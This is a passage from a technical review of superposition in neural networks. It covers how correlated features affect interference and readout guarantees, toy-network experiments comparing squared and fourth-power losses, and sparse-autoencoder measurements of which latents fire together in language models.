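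The covariances can greatly increase the variance. The variance is at most λs², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix and s² again measures how strongly the code can overlap with a single direction. For independent features with frequency p, λ is p(1 − p). If the features come in groups of g that always fire together, λ is g times as large. The variance grows by the full factor of g when all the features in a group have the same overlap with the readout.

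Suppose that ten features each have an inner product of 0.1 with a readout direction, and that each is on for 0.1% of inputs. When all ten are on, they add 1.0 to the reading. The readout's own feature also gives a reading of 1 when it is on alone, so no bias can prevent the false positive without also missing the feature in that case. The table compares three ways the ten features could fire. In the second, all ten are on once in a million inputs, and at most one is on at any other time.

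| How the ten features fire | Standard deviation of interference | Probability that all ten are on | Probability that interference exceeds 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01 | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Mostly alone, but sometimes all together | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Always together | 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

The average interference is 0.001 in all three cases. In the second case, any two features are both on once in a million inputs, exactly as often as if they were independent. All the covariances are therefore zero and the variance is the same as in the first case, yet errors are billions of times more common. Variance cannot distinguish the two cases because errors depend on several features being on at once, and pairwise statistics don't determine how often that happens.

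This also limits what we can prove from covariances. By Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, the probability that centred interference reaches 1/2 is at most four times the variance. To keep the total of these bounds over a million readouts below 1%, the variance would have to be under 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, but with 26 active features and random directions it is about 0.006. The exponential bounds need stronger assumptions about how features combine. Independence between groups of features is enough, even if features within a group depend on each other. Bernstein's inequality then applies with one term per group, but the largest total overlap of a group, which was 1.0 in the example, replaces the largest overlap μ.

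### What random directions do and do not fix

If the ten features had random directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons, their overlaps with the readout would be about 1/64 each, with random signs. Together they would typically add or subtract about √10/64, or 0.05, and whether they always fired together would make no difference to the readout. In a random code of a million directions, even the eight largest overlaps of a typical feature are around 0.07. Ten overlaps of 0.1 with a single readout essentially never occur in such a code, so a code that has them acquired them in some other way.

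The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. For random directions, aⱼ and aₗ are independent with mean zero, so the covariance terms average to zero over the draw of the code, even when the features are correlated. If a million features come in 100,000 groups of ten that always fire together, the covariance terms typically change the variance of a readout by about 0.4%.

Even with random directions, correlations can cause errors by making the number of active features vary more between inputs. If each of those 100,000 groups is on independently for 26 in a million inputs, the average number of active features is 26, as in the independent model, but 12% of inputs have at least 50. With thresholds at 1/2 and a Gaussian approximation to the interference, about 15% of inputs produce at least one wrong readout, compared with about 0.6% when all features are independent. Correlation can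 therefore break a guarantee stated for an average of k active features, but not one that assumes at most k.

### Correlation with the feature being read

The variance formula describes how other features fire with one another. How they fire with feature i itself matters too, because the interference may then have a different average when i is on and when it is off. The difference between the average readings in the two cases is

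1 + Σ aⱼ(qⱼ − rⱼ),

where qⱼ is the fraction of inputs with feature i that also have feature j, and rⱼ is the corresponding fraction among inputs without i. If the features are independent, qⱼ = rⱼ and the difference is 1. Suppose instead that j accompanies i on 80% of inputs and occurs on 5% of the others. An overlap of 0.3 then widens the difference to 1.225, and an overlap of −0.3 narrows it to 0.775. The same overlap can therefore help or harm the readout depending on which features occur together.

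A measure of interference that uses only the geometry of the code does not account for how often features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure called effective interference. For two on/off features with directions of length 1, it is the inner product of the directions multiplied by the probability that both features are on. It is proportional to the inner product across all pairs only if every pair is on together equally often. If two features never occur together, their effective interference is zero, however much their directions overlap.

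A threshold readout can still fail despite that zero. Suppose two features never occur together, and their directions have an inner product of 0.6. Whenever the second is on, the first has a reading of 0.6, so a threshold of 1/2 wrongly reports it as present. The exclusion does make it possible to fix this with a higher threshold. If no other features overlap with the first, its reading is 1 when it is present and at most 0.6 when it is absent, so a threshold of 0.8 is always right. If the two could occur together, a positive overlap would cause no further difficulty, but a negative one would lower the reading of a feature that is present.

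### Restricting inputs and reweighting them

The three ways of firing in the table differ in how often each active set occurs, and the last two also exclude some sets. Borobia and colleagues prove two results that separate the effect of frequency from the effect of exclusion.

The first concerns mean-square error. Let Aᵢⱼ be the overlap of readout i with the direction that stores feature j, with zeros in place of the diagonal, and scale the readouts so that each feature has a reading of 1 when it is the only one on. The total squared interference on an input x is the sum of (Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ)² over all readouts. Expanding the squares and averaging over inputs gives

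Σ AᵢⱼAᵢₗCⱼₗ, summed over i, j and l,

where Cⱼₗ is the average of xⱼxₗ. These averages are the second moments of the inputs. For on/off features, they are the frequencies pⱼ on the diagonal and the joint frequencies pⱼₗ elsewhere. Two distributions with the same second moments therefore give the same mean-square error for every code and every linear readout. Rare coincidences of many features have no separate effect on it, as the first two rows of the table illustrate.

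For uniformly random sets of k features, all off-diagonal second moments are equal, and a code has no pattern among pairs to exploit. Borobia and colleagues show that the mean-square interference per readout is then at least

k(m − k)(m − d)/(dm(m − 1)).

With 26 active features in the running example, the square root of the bound is about 0.08. This is also the typical interference for random directions, so no choice of directions can do noticeably better on average. The bound no longer applies when some pairs of features occur together far more often than others, and a code fitted to those pairs can have a lower error.

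The second result explains why the collision frontier does not depend on how often inputs occur. Borobia and colleagues consider all inputs with at most k active features whose active values lie between α and 1. They prove that, for every positive α up to 1, the convex hull of these inputs is the set of all vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most k.

Every such input satisfies both conditions, which proves one direction. For the other, the corners of the larger set are exactly the on/off inputs with at most k ones. These are all allowed inputs for any α, and every point in the set is a weighted average of its corners. An active set contributes its corner however rarely it occurs, so changing the frequencies leaves the hull and the frontier unchanged as long as no set's probability becomes zero.

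The argument behind the exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues extends to any list of allowed sets. A suitable bias for feature i exists if and only if the largest interference on allowed sets without i is less than 1 plus the smallest interference on allowed sets with i. Removing sets from the list cannot raise the first quantity or lower the second. For affine rules in general, the two convex hulls must not touch, and removing sets cannot enlarge either hull.

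Excluding some combinations of features can greatly extend a guarantee. Suppose each of 4,096 neurons stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1, for a total of 8,192. If any set of features can be active, the guarantee holds only up to k = 1, because two features on the same neuron cancel. If the two features on a neuron never occur together, every readout is correct on every allowed input, even with 4,096 features active at once. There are 3⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁵⁴, allowed sets. The bound for random codes would be useless for that many sets, but this code works because the features that share a neuron are exactly the ones that never occur together.

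Suppose each pair violates its exclusion on one input in a million. The guarantee for every input falls back to k = 1, although only about 0.4% of inputs contain a violation and the rest are still read correctly. Making violations a thousand times rarer would reduce the errors by the same factor but leave the guarantee at k = 1.

A proof can use frequencies if we accept a small failure probability. We can remove active sets whose total probability is at most η and prove that the readout is correct on the rest, which gives a random-input guarantee with failure probability η. Borobia and colleagues mention a possible version of their frontier that covers all but a small fraction of inputs, but do not develop it. Choosing which sets to remove is difficult because sets that are individually rare may together account for a large share of inputs.

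### Alignment between directions and co-activations

The proofs for independent features remove the covariance terms because each pair of features has covariance zero. The proofs for lists remove them because the directions are drawn independently of the data, so the products aⱼaₗ have random signs and cancel. A trained network need not satisfy either condition. The second sum in the variance formula can then become large when features that tend to fire together have overlaps of the same sign with a readout, as in the group of ten.

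Such alignment strengthens a correct reading if the group fires mostly when the feature being read is present, but produces false alarms if the group also fires without it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how training on correlated features can produce helpful interference, and gives principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, as a linear example. When the correlations in test inputs differ from those in the training data, the interference no longer lines up fully with the signal.

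A guarantee therefore has to address how the code's overlaps line up with the features that fire together, including the feature being read. The number of active features and the coherence of the code do not determine this alignment, so we have to measure it in each network.

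## Experiments on small networks with known features

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so it is hard to check whether training lines up the directions of features that fire together. In a small network trained on constructed data, we know every feature and how often any two occur together, so we can compare the learned directions with those frequencies.

In early experiments from 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders, which compress an input into d numbers and then reconstruct it, on features that came in pairs. Features that were always on together usually ended up at right angles to each other. If there was too little room for that, they lay side by side, with positive interference, or merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove their negative interference.

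### Words that occur together

Real text has richer correlations than isolated pairs. For *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out stop-words such as "the". A word is on if it occurs anywhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and the training set has about 1.6 million blocks. The network reads each word along the direction that stores it:

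x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i.

Training minimises the squared error and can adjust both the length and the direction of each wᵢ. If the length of wᵢ is below 1, the word contributes less than 1 to its own reading, and interference can make up the difference.

If two words always occur together, the network can represent both with the same vector, of squared length 1/2. When both are on, each readout gets 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from the other word, which adds up to 1. Without the ReLU, the best autoencoder does this for all correlations at once. Its matrix of inner products projects the input onto the d directions of greatest variance. If the (centred) data vary in no more than d directions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference in readout i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the amount missing from the word's own contribution.

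This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If the ReLU has to filter out interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights sum to about m. For the projection, they sum to d. With m = 10,000 words and d = 1,000 dimensions, the projection's sum is a tenth as large. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore favours the projection.

Word co-occurrences only approximately follow a small number of patterns, so the trained networks combine both methods. At d = 200, related words form clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. These clusters weaken by d = 800 but return with weight decay. The months form a circle because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to list the words seen so far, and found the same clusters and circle of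 months.

### When filtering takes over

In one test, a ReLU autoencoder of width d stores 12 artificial features that are correlated in a circle, like the months. Up to d = 5, it arranges the features in the same circle as a linear autoencoder does. From d = 6 to d = 10, it stores them in opposite pairs, as in the example of two features on one neuron, and the ReLU removes the negative interference. At d = 12, each feature has its own dimension, so the features no longer form a circle.

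In real text, different words become nearly orthogonal at different layer widths. As the layer widens, the months do so while the Roman numerals still share directions in an ordered pattern. In a network with d = 800, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half its variance. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, and apparently neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 or so.

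Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still fall into meaningful clusters, so a word can be placed near related words without being readable. The network has stored what these words have in common with their neighbours but little that is specific to them. Networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, because they use the sine and cosine of an angle in the calculation. The numbers in their training data are uncorrelated, so a circle does not prove that features interfere constructively.

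### When a companion is missing

Helpful interference becomes harmful when a word occurs without its usual companions. In the example of two identical directions, a word that occurs alone has a reading of 1/2, and so does its absent companion.

Prieto and colleagues measured the effect of interference by comparing each word's reading in real blocks with its reading when no other word is on. "Christmas" alone has a reading of only 0.2. Words such as "December" and "Day" supply most of the rest, and interference improves the reading in 81% of the validation blocks that contain "Christmas". For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network explains more than half the variance in real blocks but almost none when each word is on alone. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, interference from words such as "barometric" improves the reading in every validation block that contains it.

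The network cannot add a fixed amount to the weak readings because it needs a negative bias. A block about December raises the reading for "Christmas" even when the word is absent, and the negative bias keeps the output at or near zero. The same bias lowers the reading when "Christmas" occurs in an unrelated text. The circle of months provides some extra protection, because the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel if a block mentions all twelve.

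For this readout, the number of active features predicts difficulty poorly. An input that contains only "mbar" has k = 1, the easiest case in every theorem about random codes, yet the network's output is close to what it would be if the word were absent. A block with many related words is much easier. An every-input guarantee for the network's own readout would therefore fail at k = 1, even though the network reads the word in the blocks where it normally occurs. The training data contain few, if any, single-word blocks, so an error on one adds almost nothing to the training loss.

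### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

How much a rare error matters also depends on the loss function. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute over compressed computation, a task that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced. The network receives 100 numbers and must compute the ReLU of each with only 50 ReLU neurons. Each number is nonzero with a small probability p, and the nonzero values are distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

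The naive solution computes 50 of the functions exactly and outputs zero for the rest. When an ignored feature is active, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The original network's loss was lower, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But the paper that introduced the network already stated a suspicion that its solutions depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

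In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the gain instead to the neurons cancelling interference between features. The original network embeds the 100 numbers along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries the embedded input past the neurons to the output. The random directions overlap slightly, so the output contains a little interference. If we write this error as −Mx, where M is a fixed matrix, the neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx. They can lower the loss by cancelling part of the error without computing any more ReLUs.

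Several tests support this explanation. When M is set to zero and inputs are sparse, the network does no better than the naive solution. Replacing M with random matrices restores the advantage, which grows with the standard deviation of their entries up to about 0.03. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. However, they could not fully reproduce the trained network by hand. A solution built from M alone had a lower loss than the naive solution but a higher loss than the trained network.

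Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. With p = 2%, so that two features are active on average, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. They measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share it equally. Training under squared loss gave 0.999, while exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave values between 0.028 and 0.046.

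The network trained with the fourth-power loss uses five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 on its own neurons and −0.02 on the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the second feature had the largest output in every case they tried. This arrangement resembles the random sparse codes in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, though those compute ANDs of on/off features.

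The loss depends little on which neurons each feature uses, provided no two features share too many. A network built from the trained network's assignment and three numbers (the two weight values and a scale for the output) has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The naive solution's loss is about 28 times as high. Assigning five neurons to each feature at random gives 1.90 times the trained loss, while an even assignment with small overlaps gives 1.12 times.

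### Why the fourth power protects rare inputs

A readout that is wrong by 0.1 on every input has the same mean squared error, 0.01, as one that is wrong by 1 on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest. The mean fourth power of the error is a hundred times larger for the second readout (0.01) than for the first (0.0001).

The ten features with overlaps of 0.1 show the same effect on interference. When they mostly fire alone but all fire together once in a million inputs, those rare inputs contribute about 1% of the mean squared interference and half of the mean fourth power. Squared loss depends on interference only through pairs of features, but the fourth power also depends on how often three or four are on together, so training with a fourth-power loss can respond to the rare inputs where many features fire at once.

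In the task with 50 neurons, the exponent 2 marks the boundary because the naive solution and a solution that treats all features alike can have the same total squared error. On the 100 inputs where a single feature has the value 1, the outputs form a 100 × 100 matrix that should equal the identity. Its rank is at most 50 because every output is a combination of 50 neurons, so its total squared error is at least 50. The naive solution reaches this minimum with an error of 1 on each of the 50 features it ignores. A solution that treats all features alike can reach it with a squared error of 1/2 per input: 1/4 because the active feature is read as 1/2, and 1/4 from interference in the other 99 outputs.

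On these inputs, the two solutions have the same squared loss. On inputs with several active features, sharing has the disadvantage that a negative value of one feature can cancel a positive value of another before the ReLU. This probably explains why training under squared loss ends at the naive solution.

With the fourth power, the naive solution still has a total error of 50 on the single-feature inputs, because the fourth power of 1 is 1. If the shared solution spreads its interference evenly, its total error is about 6.3. Increasing all its outputs by 64% reduces the total to about 0.56 and gives each active feature a reading of 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the trained network's outputs are also systematically too small, which limits the interference that an active feature causes in the many inactive ones.

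Higher exponents give even more weight to the largest error, and in the limit only the largest error counts, as in an every-input guarantee. But the loss still averages over the training distribution, so a combination of features that never occurs in training has no effect on it, whatever the exponent.

### The frontier in 400 networks

Borobia and colleagues measured how these losses affect the every-input limit. They built 400 small networks, including untrained controls, for the same task without the residual connection. Networks in the main series have 50, 100 or 200 neurons and twice as many features, each active with probability 1%. For each width, they trained 20 networks under squared loss and 20 under fourth-power loss, and left 20 random. A later series added 10 networks of each type with 400 neurons.

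A feature's collision frontier is the number of active features at which no weighted sum with a threshold can still detect that feature on all inputs. The frontier was computed for every feature in each network, and the table gives the average frontier of each network's worst feature.

| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared loss | Untrained random code | Fourth-power loss minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
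| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 | 1.80 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 | 1.60 |

Under squared loss, the guarantee covers at most one active feature. With 50 neurons the frontier is exactly 1, so the worst feature cannot be detected reliably even when it is the only active feature. Some features have such short directions that mixtures of other features can imitate them. Borobia and colleagues computed each feature's leverage, which measures how much of a dimension the feature has to itself, in an earlier set of networks with 50 neurons. The leverages sum to d, so the average here is 1/2. They range from 0.01 to 0.99 under squared loss and from 0.48 to 0.52 under fourth-power loss.

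The earlier networks, trained with squared loss, also do badly on random inputs. Their own output correctly identified a single active feature only 49% of the time, roughly what we would expect if they ignored half of the features. The networks trained with fourth-power loss identified every random set of three active features tested, and 84% of the sets of four.

This protection raises the average error. On the training task, the mean squared error was 0.00119 with fourth-power loss and 0.00083 with squared loss. The second figure is almost exactly the error of the naive solution, which is 0.0833 times the 1% probability that a feature is active. The squared-loss network therefore has the lower average error even though it cannot detect some of its features.

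### How much of the frontier comes from training

Random codes already achieve most of the frontier that the fourth-power networks reach. In whole numbers of active features, the guarantee covers 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the trained networks at the four widths, and 3, 4, 6 and 8 for untrained codes. Low average interference is even weaker evidence of learning, because with the best linear readout, untrained codes have mean-square interference within 2% of the theoretical minimum. This is close to the level of the fourth-power networks, while networks trained under squared loss have 19 to 32 times the minimum.

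The advantage of trained codes over random ones also stops growing within the range of the experiment. The ratio of the trained frontier to the random one falls from 1.42 with 50 neurons to 1.18 with 400. The difference between them peaks at 200 neurons and then drops by 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.28). Across the four widths, the random frontier grows roughly like d^0.50, in line with the square-root limits proved for every-input guarantees, while the trained frontier grows roughly like d^0.41.

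The slower growth seems regular. Before training the widest networks, Borobia and colleagues extrapolated from the three smaller widths and recorded a prediction of 10.79, then measured 10.51. The two fitted curves would meet near 3,000 neurons if extended, but four widths are too few to establish that. All the networks were trained for 50,000 steps, so the widest ones may have needed more. A longer run at a fixed width would test this.

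Another experiment froze a random code and trained only the readout. The trained readouts had almost twice the minimum possible interference for their codes, but their task loss was 4.4 to 4.7 times lower than that of the minimum-interference readout. With a fixed code, then, minimizing interference does not minimize task loss. Training the code and readout together gave interference within 3% of its minimum and an even lower task loss.

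Doubling the number of features to four per neuron lowers the trained frontier to 4.31 with 100 neurons and 5.62 with 200. Training then gains only about 0.9 over a random code at both widths. Under squared loss the frontier remains at about 1.

### How sparse the inputs have to be

Sharing neurons also becomes harder as more features are active at once. In the original compressed-computation task, Bhagat and colleagues found two types of solution under squared loss. When each feature was active with probability up to about 5%, the network spread its weights over all the features. Above about 20%, it gave half the features a neuron each and mostly ignored the rest, apart from a constant offset that lowered their average error. The first type beat the naive loss only with the matrix M present, so sparse inputs alone did not produce computation in superposition.

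In the networks of Borobia and colleagues, the choice of loss affected the frontier far more than doubling the activation probability from 1% to 2% did. Under fourth-power loss, the doubling left the frontier at about 4.5 with 50 neurons and lowered it from 8.04 to 7.65 with 200. Under squared loss, the frontier stayed near 1.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested a different task, computing the AND of every pair of 100 on/off inputs. The inputs are not superposed. The network has a single layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,000, followed by a trainable linear readout. With three active inputs, training finds a solution in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron gives each input one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

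To see how this computes an AND, group the neurons by their weights for the two inputs in question. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active input, the average outputs are:

| First input | Second input | Both weights 0.1 | Only first weight 0.1 | Only second weight 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
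| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows like k²/d, which is better for small k than in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. The estimate relies on approximations that the paper does not prove. Freezing the first layer at random weights led to similar readouts, so much of the computation happens in the readout.

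The solution changes when about 10 or more of the 100 inputs are active, especially if there are no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND. In others, the first layer stays near its initial random values.

A loss can also protect rare cases by weighting their errors more heavily, instead of using a higher exponent. Newgas weighted the squared errors so that each group of pairs (both inputs on, one on or none on) had equal total weight. With three active inputs, only 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on and 4,656 have both off, so an error on a true AND counted about 1,550 times as much as one on a pair with both off. This weighting requires knowing in advance which cases to protect, whereas the fourth power gives more weight to any large errors.

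### Limits of the small networks

These networks are too narrow to show the main gap between worst-case and random-input guarantees. With 50 neurons and the fourth-power loss, the best linear readout recovers at least 95% of random active sets up to k = 4, and the worst-case frontier also reaches k = 4. Limits near √d and d/log m separate clearly only in much wider layers. The experiments can show that training changes a code's worst-case limit, but not how far typical performance would exceed that limit in a layer of 4,096 neurons.

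The networks trained with a fourth-power loss received independent features, so their codes could not make use of correlations. The word experiments had realistic correlations but used squared loss. None of these studies trained on correlated words with a fourth-power loss, which might raise the reading for "Christmas" when it appears alone but make its reading in ordinary contexts somewhat less accurate.

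Nearly all the networks have a single hidden layer and a task that scores every feature directly, so errors never pass through later layers. A language model's loss, by contrast, penalises an error in an internal feature only through its effect on next-token prediction. It is not known whether this penalty acts more like squared loss or fourth-power loss, and the answer may differ between features.

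## Measurements of which features fire together in language models

Researchers estimate a language model's features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction belongs to a latent, which is active on a token (a word or part of a word) if that token's sum includes the direction. Records of which latents are active together are the main evidence on whether natural text resembles the random inputs that the theorems assume.

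In the model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, features fire independently, so two features that are each on for 1% of tokens are on together for 0.01%, and the number of active features has a standard deviation of at most √k, where k is the average number. Work on other questions makes similar assumptions. For example, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compare two networks and assumes that features are uncorrelated.

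### Pairs of latents

Raw counts of joint activations reveal little, because two common latents often coincide by chance. In layer 3 of the small model Pythia-70m, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists a median count of 3 per pair of latents and a mean of 179, and unequal frequencies alone could produce such a spread. The phi coefficient corrects for frequency. If two latents are active on fractions p and q of the inputs and both are active on a fraction r, it is their ordinary correlation:

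φ = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used phi to group the latents of an SAE in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 latents, of which 41 are active on an average token. The sample was 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of text. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third group mostly split the English latents into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific papers.

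These groups reflect which latents appear in the same documents more than which fire on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. An average latent of this SAE is active on 0.25% of tokens, so it would fire in about 47% of blocks if its activations were spread evenly. Two latents could therefore co-occur in many blocks without ever firing on the same token, and features interfere only when they are active on the same token.

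Topics do cause dependence between features on single tokens, though. Suppose two features occur only in the same tenth of all documents and fire independently there. They fire together ten times as often as their overall frequencies predict. If they never occur in the same document, they never fire together. Grammar adds dependence within sentences. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that latents associated with adjectives co-activate strongly with nouns.

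Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found clusters of latents in GPT-2 small that jointly describe one thing, such as a position within a web address. The clusters became smaller and rarer in SAEs with more latents. But *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) reports that latents co-occur more than chance predicts even in large SAEs.

The clearest dependence is between general and specific features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. From correlations in the SAE's activations, they extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs of latents, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", or "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". These are about one in 75,000 of all possible pairs, or nearly one per latent. If a parent is on for 2% of texts and is always on when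 its child is, the two are on together 50 times as often as they would be if they were independent.

These measurements contradict both the independent model and the uniform model of Li, Jiang and colleagues. When feature directions are random, dependence between features has little effect on a readout, but in a trained code it can make the readout better or worse. Hierarchy and exclusion may help a proof that covers a list of allowed active sets, and cannot hurt it.

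### How an SAE changes the correlations

SAE training favors descriptions that use few latents. If a parent feature is always on when its child is, the child's latent can add the parent's direction to its own, so that one latent represents both features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in language models in *A is for Absorption*. *Broken Latents* reproduced it with artificial parent and child features. The trained latent for the parent fired only when the child was absent.

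Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose a parent feature is on for 10% of tokens and a child feature for 2%, always with the parent. Their phi coefficient is 0.43. After complete absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the other 8% of tokens and never together with the child's, so phi falls to −0.04.

Peng and colleagues' figures show how strongly the result can depend on the SAE. They looked for latents that detect inputs beginning with "a" and latents that detect inputs beginning with "ab". The table gives the share of "ab" inputs on which each latent fired. The last column follows from the two before it, since two latents that fire on 95% and 75% of inputs must both fire on at least 70%.

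| Latents in the SAE | "a" latent fires | "ab" latent fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 24% | 87% | 11% to 24% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 75% | 70% to 75% |

Both rows use the same embedding model, yet the measured co-activation differs by a factor of at least three. The smaller SAE also used only 32 active latents per text instead of 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the parent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes.

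An SAE can also hide dependence by learning one latent for a common combination of features. If "red triangle" has its own latent, the latents for "red" and "triangle" need not fire together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this possibility on artificial data. SAEs can create dependence as well. In experiments with controlled correlations between concepts, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Latents for a single concept look like features that occur together if they fire on the same token, or like mutually exclusive features if they divide the concept's inputs among themselves.

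Clarke's finding that clusters shrink in larger SAEs may therefore mean either that finer features really are closer to independent, or that the larger SAEs split correlated features until the correlation disappeared from the latents.

### How many latents are active at once

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on every token, so it cannot show how the number of active features varies. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies which latents for a noun disappear when a prompt gains compatible adjectives, and notes that a new latent can become active in a TopK SAE only if another switches off.

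TopK training also fixes the average rate of co-activation over all pairs of latents in an SAE, so this average contains no information about the language model. With k of m latents active on every token, exactly k(k − 1) of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs are active together. For equally frequent latents, this is about 1 − 1/k times the rate that independence predicts, or about 3% lower for k = 32. TopK therefore reduces co-activation only slightly, but because the average is fixed, any excess in some pairs must be offset by a deficit in others.

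A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so it fixes only the average number of active latents per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares BatchTopK and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with an average of 32 active latents. In the BatchTopK SAEs, the number active on a single token ranges from 1 to more than 80. A peak at the low end comes from the special marker that opens each text, which carries little information, but nothing similar explains the high end. If latents were independent and an average of 32 were active, the standard deviation would be at most 5.7, and 80 or more would be active on fewer than one in a trillion tokens.

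This contradicts the prediction of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, and the error is harmful because a guarantee for an average of 32 active features assumes that tokens with 80 almost never occur. To cover those tokens too, a random code must be about 2.5 times as wide under a fixed-set guarantee and 6.25 times as wide under an every-input guarantee, where the required width grows with k².

The average number of active latents is no more reliable than the spread, because the person who trains the SAE largely chooses it. *SAEBench* (2025) sets targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active latents for the same layer. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) looks for the correct value in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where Li, Michaud and colleagues used an SAE that averaged 41 active latents. It trains BatchTopK SAEs with averages of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 and measures how strongly ordinary inputs project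 onto each latent's direction. Latents that mix several correlated features should give large projections, both positive and negative, on many inputs.

The projections spread widely at 10 and 2,000, but much less at 200, which is close to correct according to the paper. At 750, most projections were even smaller than at 200, but a separate group was very large. The paper suggests that 750 may be too many for some latents and too few for others.

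Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. For 16,384 on/off features with random directions, Li, Jiang and colleagues' formula for the best common threshold gives a limit of about 45 active features at this width. So k = 41 would just fit, while k = 200 would need about 11,700 dimensions. If 200 is right, then either the model's code suits its inputs much better than a random code would, or a one-step readout misreads many features.

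The number of active features may also change within a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, at different positions in texts from The Pile. It rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics do not change over time. Intrinsic dimension is not a count of active features, but if the two rise together, a guarantee has to cover the number of features active at late tokens, not just the average number. An SAE with the same k at every position would then allow too few features at late tokens.

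### Very frequent and very rare latents

If the 41 active latents in layer 12 were equally common, each would be active on 0.25% of tokens. Some latents, called dense latents, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied them mainly in Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. It found 21 dense latents in layer 25 that raise or lower the chance that the next token begins with a particular letter. These were 20% of the dense latents in that layer, so the layer has about 105. Since each is active on at least 10% of tokens, an average token has at least ten dense latents active.

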